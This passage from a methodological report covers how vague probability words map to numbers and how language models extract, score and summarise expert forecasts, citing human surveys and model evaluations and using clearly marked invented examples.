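| Possible or possibly | No number | Not on the scale | 50% (53%) | 40–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 20% (80%) | 20–30% |

The sources mostly agree on "likely". They agree less on "unlikely", which the analysts put at the very bottom of the official band.

Deadlines need translating as well. In Wark's survey, two thirds of respondents took "next year or so" to mean one to two years. They disagreed more about "next few years", which 19% took to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five.

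Lehner and colleagues used the third approach. A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), gives one reason to expect readers who know the context to choose a different number. People take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, and also when its consequences are severe. If authors choose words in the same way, readers who make this adjustment recover the intended meaning. But these readers may instead be mixing in their own forecast of the event. How far analysts do this is disputed, as a later section explains.

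The Iraq estimate's forecast about outside actors and violence shows how much the choice of method can affect a score. Lehner's readers took "not likely" to mean about 17% on average, while the middle of today's official band for "unlikely" is 32.5%. The only verdict on the forecast went against it, so its Brier score is 0.69 using the readers' average and 0.46 using the official midpoint. An analyst comparing two authors could easily mistake a difference of this size for a difference in skill.

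Evidence of how a particular author uses probability words is better than any general method. Vogel and colleagues report that individuals use these words consistently but differ from one another. A coder should therefore look for places where the author gave both a word and a number. Mandel's analysts, for instance, used "almost certain" for 9/10, which is below the official band for that term, and "very unlikely" for 1/10, which is within its band.

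### Why "possible" and negative phrases are hardest

Strictly, "possible" means only that something is not impossible. Kent's example is a race with ten horses, any of which could possibly win, "even the one with three legs". He wanted analysts to keep the word for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". He admits that in ordinary speech the word also means a fairly low probability, under 20%, 30% or 40%.

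The average reading does not show this split. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students how probable it was that a chemical causes cancer if scientists class it as a "possible" human carcinogen. The mean was 43%, but only three students gave an answer from 31% to 49%. About a third said 50%, perhaps to say that they did not know. In the studies that Mosteller and Youtz collected, averages ranged from 27% to 55% for "possible" and from 62% to 80% for "probable".

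The students' answers also depended on the order of the questions. Those who had just rated "possible" gave "probable" an average of 70%, and those who rated "probable" first gave it 60%. Similarly, when a reader codes a long list of forecasts, each number they assign can influence the next.

When an expert says only that an event is "possible", a coder has good reason to record the event as mentioned without a probability. Recording 50% would attribute to the expert a forecast they didn't give.

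Negative phrases cause a different problem, because the probability people assign to "unlikely" is not simply 100% minus the one they assign to "likely". In the 1967 study *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases*, 188 people gave "quite likely" an average of 79% and "quite unlikely" an average of 11%, not 21%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz also found, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, that positive words are generally closer to 50% than their negatives.

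Mosteller and Youtz give a rule of thumb that adding "very" to a word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale, and negating the word puts it equally close to the opposite end. If "likely" is 70%, or 30 points from certainty, then "very likely" is 85% and "unlikely" is 15%, each 15 points from its end of the scale. For "quite likely" at 79%, the rule gives 10.5% for "quite unlikely", close to the 11% in the 1967 study. A coder who instead subtracts "likely" from 100% records "unlikely" as 30%, twice the usual reading.

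Official scales are also mistakenly symmetrical, which may be why readers depart from them most at the low end. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's ranges matched the official ones least for "unlikely" and second least for "very unlikely".

Longer negative sentences can be worse. In one question, Wark quoted an analyst who wrote of North Korea's respect for American power that "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude", then asked analysts how probable it was that North Korean provocations would continue. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Part of this spread came from the question, which Wark admits did not follow from the sentence. Coders can make the same error if they write an event statement about a slightly different event from the one the author discussed.

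### How language models read the same words

A language model can assign these numbers much more cheaply than a panel of readers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions. They gave each model each expression ten times without a surrounding sentence, asked what probability it conveys, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

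On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and they almost always placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" where people do. They placed most of the other words higher than people do. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. The models also varied most on this word.

The shift is smaller for other words, and the paper's comparison of opposites indicates its rough size. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, as the halving rule predicts, while the models' averages add up to about 96. The models therefore read the two words about 5 points too high on average. Petridis and colleagues found some sign that the excess is about 2 points larger for negative words, but 19 models are too few to be sure. A 5-point error matters less than the disagreement between individual people, but it does not shrink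 as the number of forecasts grows, because it always goes in the same direction.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the shift, and it introduced strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and in one trial it gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text. Anyone using a model as a coder should include a few words with obvious values to catch such failures.

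Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials for each model.

Two benchmarks help to interpret the result. A model that ignores the question and always ends at 50 has an expected error of 25. At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model loses something if it uses only a few values. With *k* equally spaced values, each covers a band 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so

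Lowest possible error = 25/*k*

GPT-5.5's final answers took 15 different values, so its error could not have been lower than 1.7. It was 4.5. Someone who always chose the correct one of the seven official bands and answered with its midpoint would have an error of about 4.7. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15.0. Four small models had errors between 26 and 28, worse than always answering 50.

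This tests consistency, not correctness. A model that wrote "possible" to mean 90% and read "possible" as 90% would pass. Forecast extraction also differs from the test because an expert chooses the word and the model only reads it. The test can still rule out some models, because a model that cannot recover its own meaning is unlikely to recover an author's.

Earlier models were less reliable. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. They found significant differences on 11 expressions for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human one, and its median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. Results for English are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would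 code a Chinese policy journal.

By late 2025, GPT-5 closely matched human judgments of how certain simple sentences sounded. Eikema and colleagues labeled 100 short answers to trivia questions by how certain they sounded, and GPT-5's labels had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs. Most of these answers contained one claim and one hedge from a fixed list, which made them much easier to label than an essay.

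Sentences often contain several hedges. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of the numerical values people give to 115 expressions. When a text contained more than one expression, they averaged the values, because an earlier study found that listeners do the same. Averaging can give badly wrong probabilities for forecasts. In the Jane's forecast of Israeli-led strikes on Iran, the hedges of 30% and 70% average to 50%, but they should be multiplied, which gives 21%.

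Duan and colleagues also tried a method called VOCAL, which uses a model's hedged answers to questions with known solutions to find the value for each word that best predicts which answers are correct. Using this method on experts' forecasts before measuring the experts' calibration would be a mistake. If 60% of the events that an author called "almost certain" occurred, the method would set "almost certain" close to 60%, and an overconfident author would look well calibrated.

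### Reading the author's belief and not one's own

These tests of single words don't show whether a model can keep its own opinion out of its interpretation. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) provided the first clear evidence that models often cannot, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed people and models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the *speaker* thought the statement was.

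The first part of the study used statements that nobody could know to be true or false. The researchers combined 60 of these statements with 14 expressions of uncertainty and collected 28 answers from each of 94 people. They then gave ten models the same task, and seven agreed with the human answers more closely than a typical individual did. GPT-4's average reading of an expression differed from the human average by 4.6 points, compared with 8.9 for an individual.

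The second part used 60 statements of general knowledge, some true, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru, and some false. The speaker's words were the same as before, so the answers should not have depended on whether the statement was true. The six best models' answers averaged 7.0 points lower when it was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The effect varied greatly between words and reached 49.5 points for "possible", again the vaguest word.

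Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 more statements from school science questions. Nine of the ten models showed the effect, with gaps ranging from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B had been among the best at interpreting statements that nobody could check, so a model can be good at interpreting words such as "likely" and still show the effect.

The effect also appeared when ChatGPT wrote headlines. The researchers gave it two passages in which scientists believed a claim to be "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline may be better for the public, but a coder who relied on it would record the wrong probability for the scientists.

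All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones, but deliberately left out speakers and statements to study the words alone. Their test therefore does not show whether the problem has gone away, however well a model performs on it.

For old forecasts, this bias would act like hindsight in human readers and make authors look like better forecasters than they were. Lehner's readers gave probabilities 22 points higher to events that occurred than to events that did not. A 7-point shift from the model's own knowledge would equal nearly a third of that gap.

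The question should therefore ask for the author's estimate, as in "What probability does this author give to the event?" This is necessary but not enough, since Belem and colleagues asked about the speaker in every case and the models' prior knowledge still affected their answers.

Keeping the outcome from the reader is safer. With a model, this means choosing one whose training data end before the event, or coding forecasts before they resolve. As another precaution, Wark changed the names of all the people and countries in the test sentences. A coder can do the same, or replace the event with something neutral and see whether the number changes. But disguising the event removes context that may legitimately affect what the author's words mean.

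Coders should also keep every reading and not only the average. For a word such as "possible", the average may be a number that almost nobody chose. It also flatters the author, because for any set of readings

Average of the readers' Brier scores = Brier score of the average reading + variance of the readings

Ratings from the students who rated "possible" first had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, or a variance of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Averaging these ratings before scoring would lower the Brier score by that amount. By comparison, the forecasts from Lehner's documents beat a constant forecast of 61% by only 0.04.

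Asking one model the same question many times does not reproduce the spread of human readers' interpretations. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers cluster much more tightly than people's, and this held for GPT-4 even when they made its sampling more random. A model that answers 70% ten times is consistent, but people reading the same document may still have understood anything from 50% to 90%.

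## Extracting forecasts automatically from large collections of text

Human coding is too slow and costly for large collections of text, but language models can read them cheaply. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used the model DeepSeek V3 to break Italian tax-court decisions into separate legal questions, at about $0.0035 per decision. At that price, the 330,000 or so decisions it processed would cost less than $1,200. Extracting forecasts is similar work, since the model has to find each question in a long document and record how the author answered it. The main difficulty is verifying the records, because there are too many to check by hand.

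### From an interview to a record

A program usually starts by splitting long documents, because language models may leave things out when they read a long text all at once. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) cut stock analysts' reports into pieces of fewer than 2,000 characters to reduce this risk. But splitting can separate a forecast from the words needed to understand it, such as the interviewer's question. It helps to cut only between paragraphs and to attach the speaker's name and the date to every piece.

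The program then looks for statements about the future. One way is to train a classifier, a program that sorts sentences into categories, on examples that people have labeled. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) used a classifier trained on 6,800 labeled sentences to pick out 9,540 future-related sentences from Wikipedia. But plans, wishes and questions can be about the future without predicting anything.

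Large language models can follow a more detailed definition. Jonny Spicer, of the organization Sage, posted a prompt online for finding implicit, conditional, comparative and negative predictions about AI. A prediction must be specific enough to prove true or false and have an identifiable time frame, so "AI will continue to improve" does not count. But one of the prompt's examples of a valid prediction, that current systems won't achieve full self-driving without far more data, has no time frame.

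Lehner's coders kept vague forecasts. Dropping them makes scoring easier, but the results then cover only the author's most precise statements, which may be more or less accurate than the rest.

Next, the program rewrites each forecast to stand alone, replacing "it" with a name and "next year" with a date. Piccioli and colleagues had their model write every legal question as a clause beginning with "whether". This form would suit forecasts too, because "whether the terminal will open by the end of 2026" names the event without implying that it will or won't happen.

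Rewriting a passage as a forecast can easily change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for claims extracted for fact-checking, which also apply to forecasts. Entailment means the source text supports the claim. Coverage means the extracted claims include everything checkable in the source. Decontextualization means the claim includes any context that would change the verdict on it. The paper's extraction program, Claimify, also identifies ambiguous passages that the context can't clarify. The source text supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

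Suppose that a magazine publishes an interview with a port economist, Ana Ruiz, on March 3, 2025. In this invented passage, she is talking about the port of Northport:

> The new terminal will probably open by the end of next year, if the dredging permit comes through this summer. The mayor says it will double the port's traffic, and I'd love to see that. I don't expect it to take much business from Rotterdam, though.

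A careful program would produce these two records of her forecasts.

| Field | Opening | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The new terminal at Northport will open | The new terminal at Northport will take much business from Rotterdam |
| Speaker | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Date of statement | March 3, 2025 | March 3, 2025 |
| Deadline | December 31, 2026 | None given |
| Condition | The port gets its dredging permit in summer 2025 | None given |
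| Hedge | "probably" | "I don't expect" |
| Exact quotation | "The new terminal will probably open by the end of next year, if the dredging permit comes through this summer." | "I don't expect it to take much business from Rotterdam, though." |
| Repeated in | "So, a new terminal next year." | – |
| Probability | Blank | Blank |

The probability stays blank until a reader or model interprets the hedge. The deadline depends on the date of the interview, so a program that used the date of a 2026 reprint would put the opening a year too late. The mayor's forecast needs its own record, with the mayor as speaker and Ruiz as the person reporting it. Her comment that she would love to see traffic double is a wish, so it gets no record.

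Near the end, Ruiz repeats her forecast about the opening. The program should merge the two statements so that her opinion isn't counted twice. It should also keep both quotations, because the second leaves out "probably" and the condition, and whoever assigns the probability may want to consider that.

### Early systems for Twitter

Before large language models, researchers had to write rules or train a classifier for each kind of event. *TwitterPaul* (UzZaman, Blanco and Matthews, 2012) extracted predictions about the 64 games of the 2010 football World Cup.

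TwitterPaul used a grammar, a set of rules for how words can combine. One rule matched a team's name, up to two other words, an optional phrase such as "will" or "going to", and then a word for winning. It matched "Brazil will win" and "Spain is going to win". The system then used the tweet's date and the tournament schedule to work out which game the author meant. Essays rarely come with a comparable list of possible events and their dates.

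The grammar separated strong predictions, such as "i predict Portugal will win for sure", from weaker ones, such as "Spain wins". Other categories covered support, other people's predictions, retweets, questions and conditions. The grammar extracted 538,000 statements from about 16 million tweets.

Two measures show how well such a system works:

Precision = correct extractions / all extractions

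Recall = correct extractions / all forecasts in the text

For strong predictions, precision was 88.6% and recall was 78.6%. For weak ones, precision was only 40.8%, although recall was 95.2%. A program that doesn't know the Spanish name for Germany may, for example, recognize only "2-0 Australia" in the tweet "Alemania 2-0 Australia" and record a win for the wrong team. The recall figures are probably too high, because UzZaman and colleagues appear to have labeled only the 300 statements that the grammar extracted from their test sample. Predictions that the grammar missed would then not lower the recall figures.

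The system forecast each game by treating each statement as a vote. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier score), with a draw counted as half a win.

| Source of the forecast | Number of statements | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | – | 0.396 |
| Strong predictions | 150,000 | 0.420 |
| All extracted statements | 538,000 | 0.426 |
| Every mention of a team | 10.9 million | 0.432 |
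| Statements of support | 97,000 | 0.442 |
| 50% for each team | – | 0.442 |

Including the less reliable statements made the forecasts slightly worse, and fans' statements of support predicted results no better than a coin toss. The differences are small for a sample of 64 games, but they suggest that a program should separate what authors expect from what they want.

Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, built their system, TwiVer, around this distinction. Seven paid readers labeled each of 3,543 tweets about elections, sports and awards. They rated whether the tweet's author thought a contender would win, on a five-point scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No", and separately how much the author wanted it. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize the tweet authors' expectations from nearby words, punctuation and sentence structure.

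The classifier reduced the five levels to positive, neutral and negative, so it treated "will win" and "will probably win" alike. It also gave each label a probability, but this was an estimate of how likely the label was to be correct, not of how likely the tweet's author thought the win was. Using it as an imputed probability would be a serious mistake.

Swamy and colleagues counted a tweet as predicting a win if TwiVer was more than 64% confident. At that threshold, precision was 80.1% and recall was 44.3%. Missing more than half of the predictions matters little when thousands of people tweet about the same contest, but it would leave the coding of a single essay badly incomplete. Some errors came from contrasts that a person would easily follow. One tennis fan wrote that "the heart wants Nadal to win" but "the mind points to a Djokovic win", and TwiVer recorded a prediction that Nadal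 would win.

TwiVer picked the contender with the most positive tweets. Swamy and colleagues report that in nine of ten kinds of contest, this beat both counting tweets and measuring how favorable they were. But their figures show eight clear wins and two ties, one with counting tweets for the football World Cup and one with both other methods for tennis.

The classifier's performance also varied on new subjects. When the researchers removed Indian elections from its training data, its F1 score on tweets about those elections fell from 60.3 to 39.0. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

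### Tests of language models

Large language models can extract experts' forecasts without being trained for each kind of event, but researchers have rarely compared their extractions with those of human coders. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 an article that Isaac Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. Arb Research had already coded the article by hand in its study of three science-fiction writers, which took about eight person-weeks.

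Arb had found 14 predictions about technology. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model extracted 15, which matched 10 of Arb's, for a recall of 71%. All 15 matched something on Arb's list, so several must have been duplicates or parts of the same prediction. Spicer thinks the model left out two predictions about fertility because they didn't seem to concern technology, and merged two about space with similar ones. Another call to a language model did the matching, so matching errors could have changed these figures.

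The model also graded the predictions on Arb's three-point scale, from wrong to right. After Spicer adjusted the prompt to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, the two sets of grades agreed for 7 of the 10 matched predictions.

GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions depending on the run, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, while o1 extracted between 12 and 17. A run that produces six separate predictions can find at most 43% of Arb's list. The test used a single article and both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

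In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer extracted predictions from a longer text, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI might develop in each year to 2026. Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini process the scenario in pieces of up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). After a first pass, Spicer gave the model the list of predictions it had found and asked it to look for more.

Spicer had recorded 33 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The model recorded 29, and Spicer judged 23 of them valid, a precision of 79%. Spicer had missed two of the valid ones, including one about 2022 in the section on 2024. If each valid extraction was a separate prediction, the two lists contained 35 predictions, of which the model found 66% and Spicer 94%. Human lists are therefore an imperfect standard, and a program scored against one can lose precision for finding a real prediction that the coder overlooked.

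Some of the model's errors would distort later scores. For example, it merged forecasts about the size, training time and cost of the largest models into one. If three such forecasts are independent and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all three do is only 51%, so giving the merged forecast a probability of 80% makes the author look overconfident.

The model also added deadlines that were not in the text. In Kokotajlo's section on 2024, China's leaders bring forward their timeline for when they could annex Taiwan, and the model turned this into a prediction for 2030. The prompt that Spicer posted makes such errors more likely, because it includes an instruction to estimate a year when the text is unclear. Leaving the deadline blank in those cases would be safer.

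Dates remain a problem for current models. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, Ning and Zhu (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to extract events from news and official notices about Australia's electricity market. They checked 20 of the news articles by hand. In 17, the model recorded at least one detail the article didn't support, and in 8 it left something out. The model gave the wrong time for 23 of the 65 events whose time they could assess, or 35%. About 10% of the 2026 articles yielded no valid record.

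The records were not specifically experts' predictions, and the counts do not measure how serious each unsupported detail was. Some of the errors may be differences of interpretation. In the official notices, the reviewers judged the affected period to be wrong in 5 of 10 cases, but a second reader agreed with how they coded that field in only 2 of 5.

A program's errors can also make an author's predictions look less accurate than they were. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu used ChatGPT to list predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron, then checked the posts that ChatGPT linked to. Luu disagreed with some of ChatGPT's readings, mostly ones that would have counted against Zitron.

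People make the same mistake. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. But Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Dropping half of an "either/or" statement like this makes a safe prediction look bold. Luu left the prediction out because it was almost certain to come true.

### Checking the output

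A researcher can measure how stable a program's output is by running the same text through it several times. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) processed one interview transcript ten times, with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. A limitation the speaker mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten results. Less randomness made the results more consistent, but the model then sometimes missed finer points. Consistent results can also be incomplete, since a program may leave out the same forecast every time.

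Combining several runs can recover forecasts that a single run misses. If a forecast has a 70% chance of appearing in each run and the runs are independent, it has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of three. But the combined list also includes every forecast invented in any run, so the program has to check each entry against the text.

The simplest check is to require an exact quotation and search for it in the source. The system in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) makes the model attach a source passage to each item and discards items without support. Piccioli and colleagues check legal citations similarly. A separate program finds the citations in both the court decision and the model's output, converts them to a standard form, and deletes any that appear only in the output.

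A program could check deadlines the same way, by flagging any year that isn't in the passage and can't be worked out from a phrase such as "next year" and the date of the statement. This check would have caught the invented 2030 deadline.

A quotation that appears in the source can still misrepresent the forecast. "OpenAI will collapse" could be an exact quotation from a sentence that continues "or raise much more money", so the record should contain the whole sentence and preferably the ones around it. A person should then compare a random sample of records with the full documents, because someone who read only the records would notice some invented forecasts but none of the missing ones.

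Useful results don't prove that the extraction is accurate. Ning and Zhu used their extracted news to forecast electricity prices. The better of their two methods reduced the average error by 3.6%, but using only the counts of articles and failed extractions reduced it by 3.0%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from knowing that there was news, regardless of its content. Anyone who uses extracted forecasts to predict events should make the same comparison.

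### Putting the same questions to every document

Researchers can also write the questions first, as Lehner and colleagues suggested for comparing sources, and have a language model answer them from each text. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, Kim and Lim (2026) did this with ten questions about each of 41,640 reports on American companies by analysts at one brokerage. They asked, for example, whether the analyst expected revenue to grow, competitors to become stronger or regulation to become more favorable.

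The model, Qwen3.5-122B, had to answer from the report alone. It scored each answer from −3 (strongly unfavorable) to +3 (strongly favorable) and gave one line of evidence. It could give a zero only if the analyst expressed a neutral view. If the report didn't cover the subject or was unclear, the model had to leave the score empty. About 65% of the reports contained nothing about dividends and share repurchases, while only 3% contained nothing about events that might move the share price.

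Putting the same fixed questions to every text shows which ones an author did not address. Open-ended extraction does not show this directly, because it only lists what authors wrote. How to treat unanswered questions when pooling opinions is a separate problem. Fixed questions also ensure that the answers concern the same event and deadline, whereas ten experts writing freely about a war may predict a ceasefire, a peace agreement and an end to major fighting, all by different dates.

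Quality is also easier to measure. Each document has one answer per question, so a researcher can compare two runs, or a model and a human reader, without first matching up the extracted forecasts.

Fixed questions miss anything their author didn't think to ask. Kim and Lim's scores predicted analysts' later decisions less well for banks and property companies, perhaps because none of the questions covered credit quality or occupancy rates. Open-ended extraction can find such subjects, so a sensible approach is to run it on a sample of documents, use the results to write the questions, and then apply those questions to the whole collection.

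A fixed question may also lead a model to give an answer that isn't in the text. Kim and Lim asked whether the analyst expected the company's next earnings to beat other analysts' forecasts. In their example, a report on the chipmaker Nvidia, the model's evidence was that earnings had beaten such forecasts in the past, which is weak evidence of what the analyst expected next. Searching the report for the quotation would not catch this error. Their prompt also lets the model paraphrase its evidence, so an exact search would not always work.

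Kim and Lim hid company names and target prices, the share prices that analysts expect, to stop the model from relying on prior knowledge. The scores identified changes in target prices about equally well with and without this masking. The model may still have recognized the companies, because the masked report on Nvidia mentioned the company's GTC conference and what the analyst called the best results in the history of the semiconductor industry.

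The scores helped somewhat to predict what analysts would do next. Kim and Lim tested how often they could rank a report followed by a higher target price above one followed by no change, where guessing would succeed half the time. Adding the scores to the company's sector and the latest price change raised the success rate from 62.1% to 64.0%. For lower target prices, it rose from 57.9% to 61.2%. But they did not compare the scores with human readings of the same reports, so it is unclear how often the scores reflected what the analysts meant.

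These scores measure how favorable an analyst's view is, not how probable an outcome is. A +3 for revenue growth, which is strongly favorable, could mean that the analyst is nearly certain of modest growth or sees a fair chance of a boom. Extracting a probability requires asking what chance the author gives a specific event by a specific deadline, with "not stated" as a possible answer.

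## What language-model summaries of expert opinion keep and lose

Extracting and coding every forecast separately takes time, so many people instead ask a language model to summarize what the experts think and then give a probability. Some put all the essays into one long prompt, while others have the model summarize each essay separately and then write an overview of the summaries. With one long prompt, the model can still account for a hedge that its summary left out, because the full essays are available when it gives its probability, whereas the second method leaves it with only the summaries.

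Forecasting systems also summarize news before using it. The system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) searched for articles, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarized the rest, because the model could not take in the full texts. It then asked the model for a forecast based on the summaries. Current models can read far more at once, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) still used a prompt built on news summaries. These systems ask for the model's own forecast, not the experts' opinion, but in both cases the answer depends on what the summaries preserve.

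### Five commentaries and one summary

Suppose that five commentators write about whether two invented countries, Valdoria and Estria, will sign a trade agreement by the end of 2027.

| Commentator | Position | Main reason | Imputed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | A deal "will probably be signed" | A trade ministry briefing | 70% |
| Berg | "I lean toward a deal" | The same briefing | 60% |
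| Costa | A deal is "more likely than not" | Both countries need the exports | 60% |
| Dahl | "There will be no deal" | Neither side will give way on fishing rights | 5% |
| Evans | "Very likely" if the opposition wins in May; otherwise "the talks are over" | Only the opposition would compromise on fishing | Blank |

A model might summarize them like this:

> Most analysts expect Valdoria and Estria to sign a trade agreement in 2027, especially if the opposition wins in May, although some doubts remain over fishing rights.

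Someone who read only this summary could reasonably put the probability at 75% or more, which is higher than any of the four unconditional views, whose average is 49%. Evans's probability is blank because Evans doesn't say how likely the opposition is to win. If the opposition has a 40% chance based on polls, and "very likely" means 90% and "the talks are over" means 5%, Evans's view implies 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, and the average of all five is 47%. Whatever the opposition's chances, that average stays between 40% and 57%, and the median is 60%. Choosing between the average and the median is a separate problem, but both are lower than the probability a reader could reasonably take from the summary.

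Each phrase in the summary has some basis in the commentaries. But "expect" is stronger than "lean toward", and the summary weakens Dahl's flat denial to "some doubts". "Especially if" implies that a deal is likely even if the opposition loses, which Evans denies. "Most" also counts Adler and Berg separately, although both rely on the same briefing.

### Lost hedges and broader claims

The best measurements of lost hedges come from medicine. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used a rule-based program to search 1,200 clinical documents for phrases that showed how certain a doctor was of a finding, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", and found 9,184. Three models then summarized the documents for other clinicians, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The last column is the product of the two before it.

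| Model and request | Findings that reached the summary | Of these, certainty unchanged | Findings kept with certainty unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55% | 43% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 68% | 63% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 62% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, plain | 53% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, instructed | 59% | 56% | 33% |

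With the plain request, about 40% of the findings that reached the summary appeared as definite statements, and only about 2% became more hedged. The errors therefore do not cancel out when someone summarizes many documents. This is a larger problem than the omissions in the first column, which are not serious because a summary has to leave things out.

These figures may not carry over exactly to expert essays. About a third of the phrases were plain negations such as "no" or "ruled out", so the rate for hedges alone could be higher or lower. Two reviewers also found that the program extracted only 82% of a sample correctly.

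Summaries may lose more hedges from interviews than from written text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos contained fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts, while formal hedges became slightly more frequent. An economist who says "I guess" may therefore sound surer in a summary than one who writes "it is possible that". The headlines that Belem and colleagues collected from ChatGPT also suggest that a model drops hedges more readily from claims it rates as true, which would bias a summary toward the model's own rating of the claim.

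Summaries can also make a claim broader without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped the quantities or groups that a result applied to, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One study found that certain doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo "through 26 weeks". Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the 26 weeks, which is like leaving out a forecast's deadline.

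Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The number rose to 31 in summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 in those by ChatGPT-4o and 89 in those by Llama 3.3 70B. Shortening a text need not make it more general. When medical experts summarized 100 full articles for other doctors, their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries. However, the test counts even a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a generalization, and such a change would rarely affect a forecast.

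When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of generalized summaries rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instruction that Du and colleagues used helped all three of their models, perhaps because it named the specific error to avoid. The two studies also used different models and texts, which could also explain the different results.

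When a summary is itself summarized, hedges can be lost in both rounds. If each round preserves the certainty of 45% of the statements it keeps, and the losses are independent, about 20% of the statements left after two rounds still have their original certainty. The second round may lose a smaller share, because the hedges that survive the first are probably the hardest to drop. The closest test is *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a single model. In some fields, the model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract, which is already a summary, than when it read the discussion section.

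### Disagreement that turns into consensus

Leaving out one dissenter can change a forecast considerably. Without Dahl, the average of the unconditional views on the trade agreement rises from 49% to 63%.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent minority opinions. For each of two questions, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarized the opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions that their writers considered minority views scored up to 0.08 lower on tariff policy and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes people's lives. Scores for randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002.

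A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. Some gap is reasonable, since a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will represent common views better. But people who considered themselves a minority also often wrote that they were unsure, and the study suggests that this made their opinions easier to overlook. Summaries may therefore leave out both minority views and the uncertainty expressed with them.

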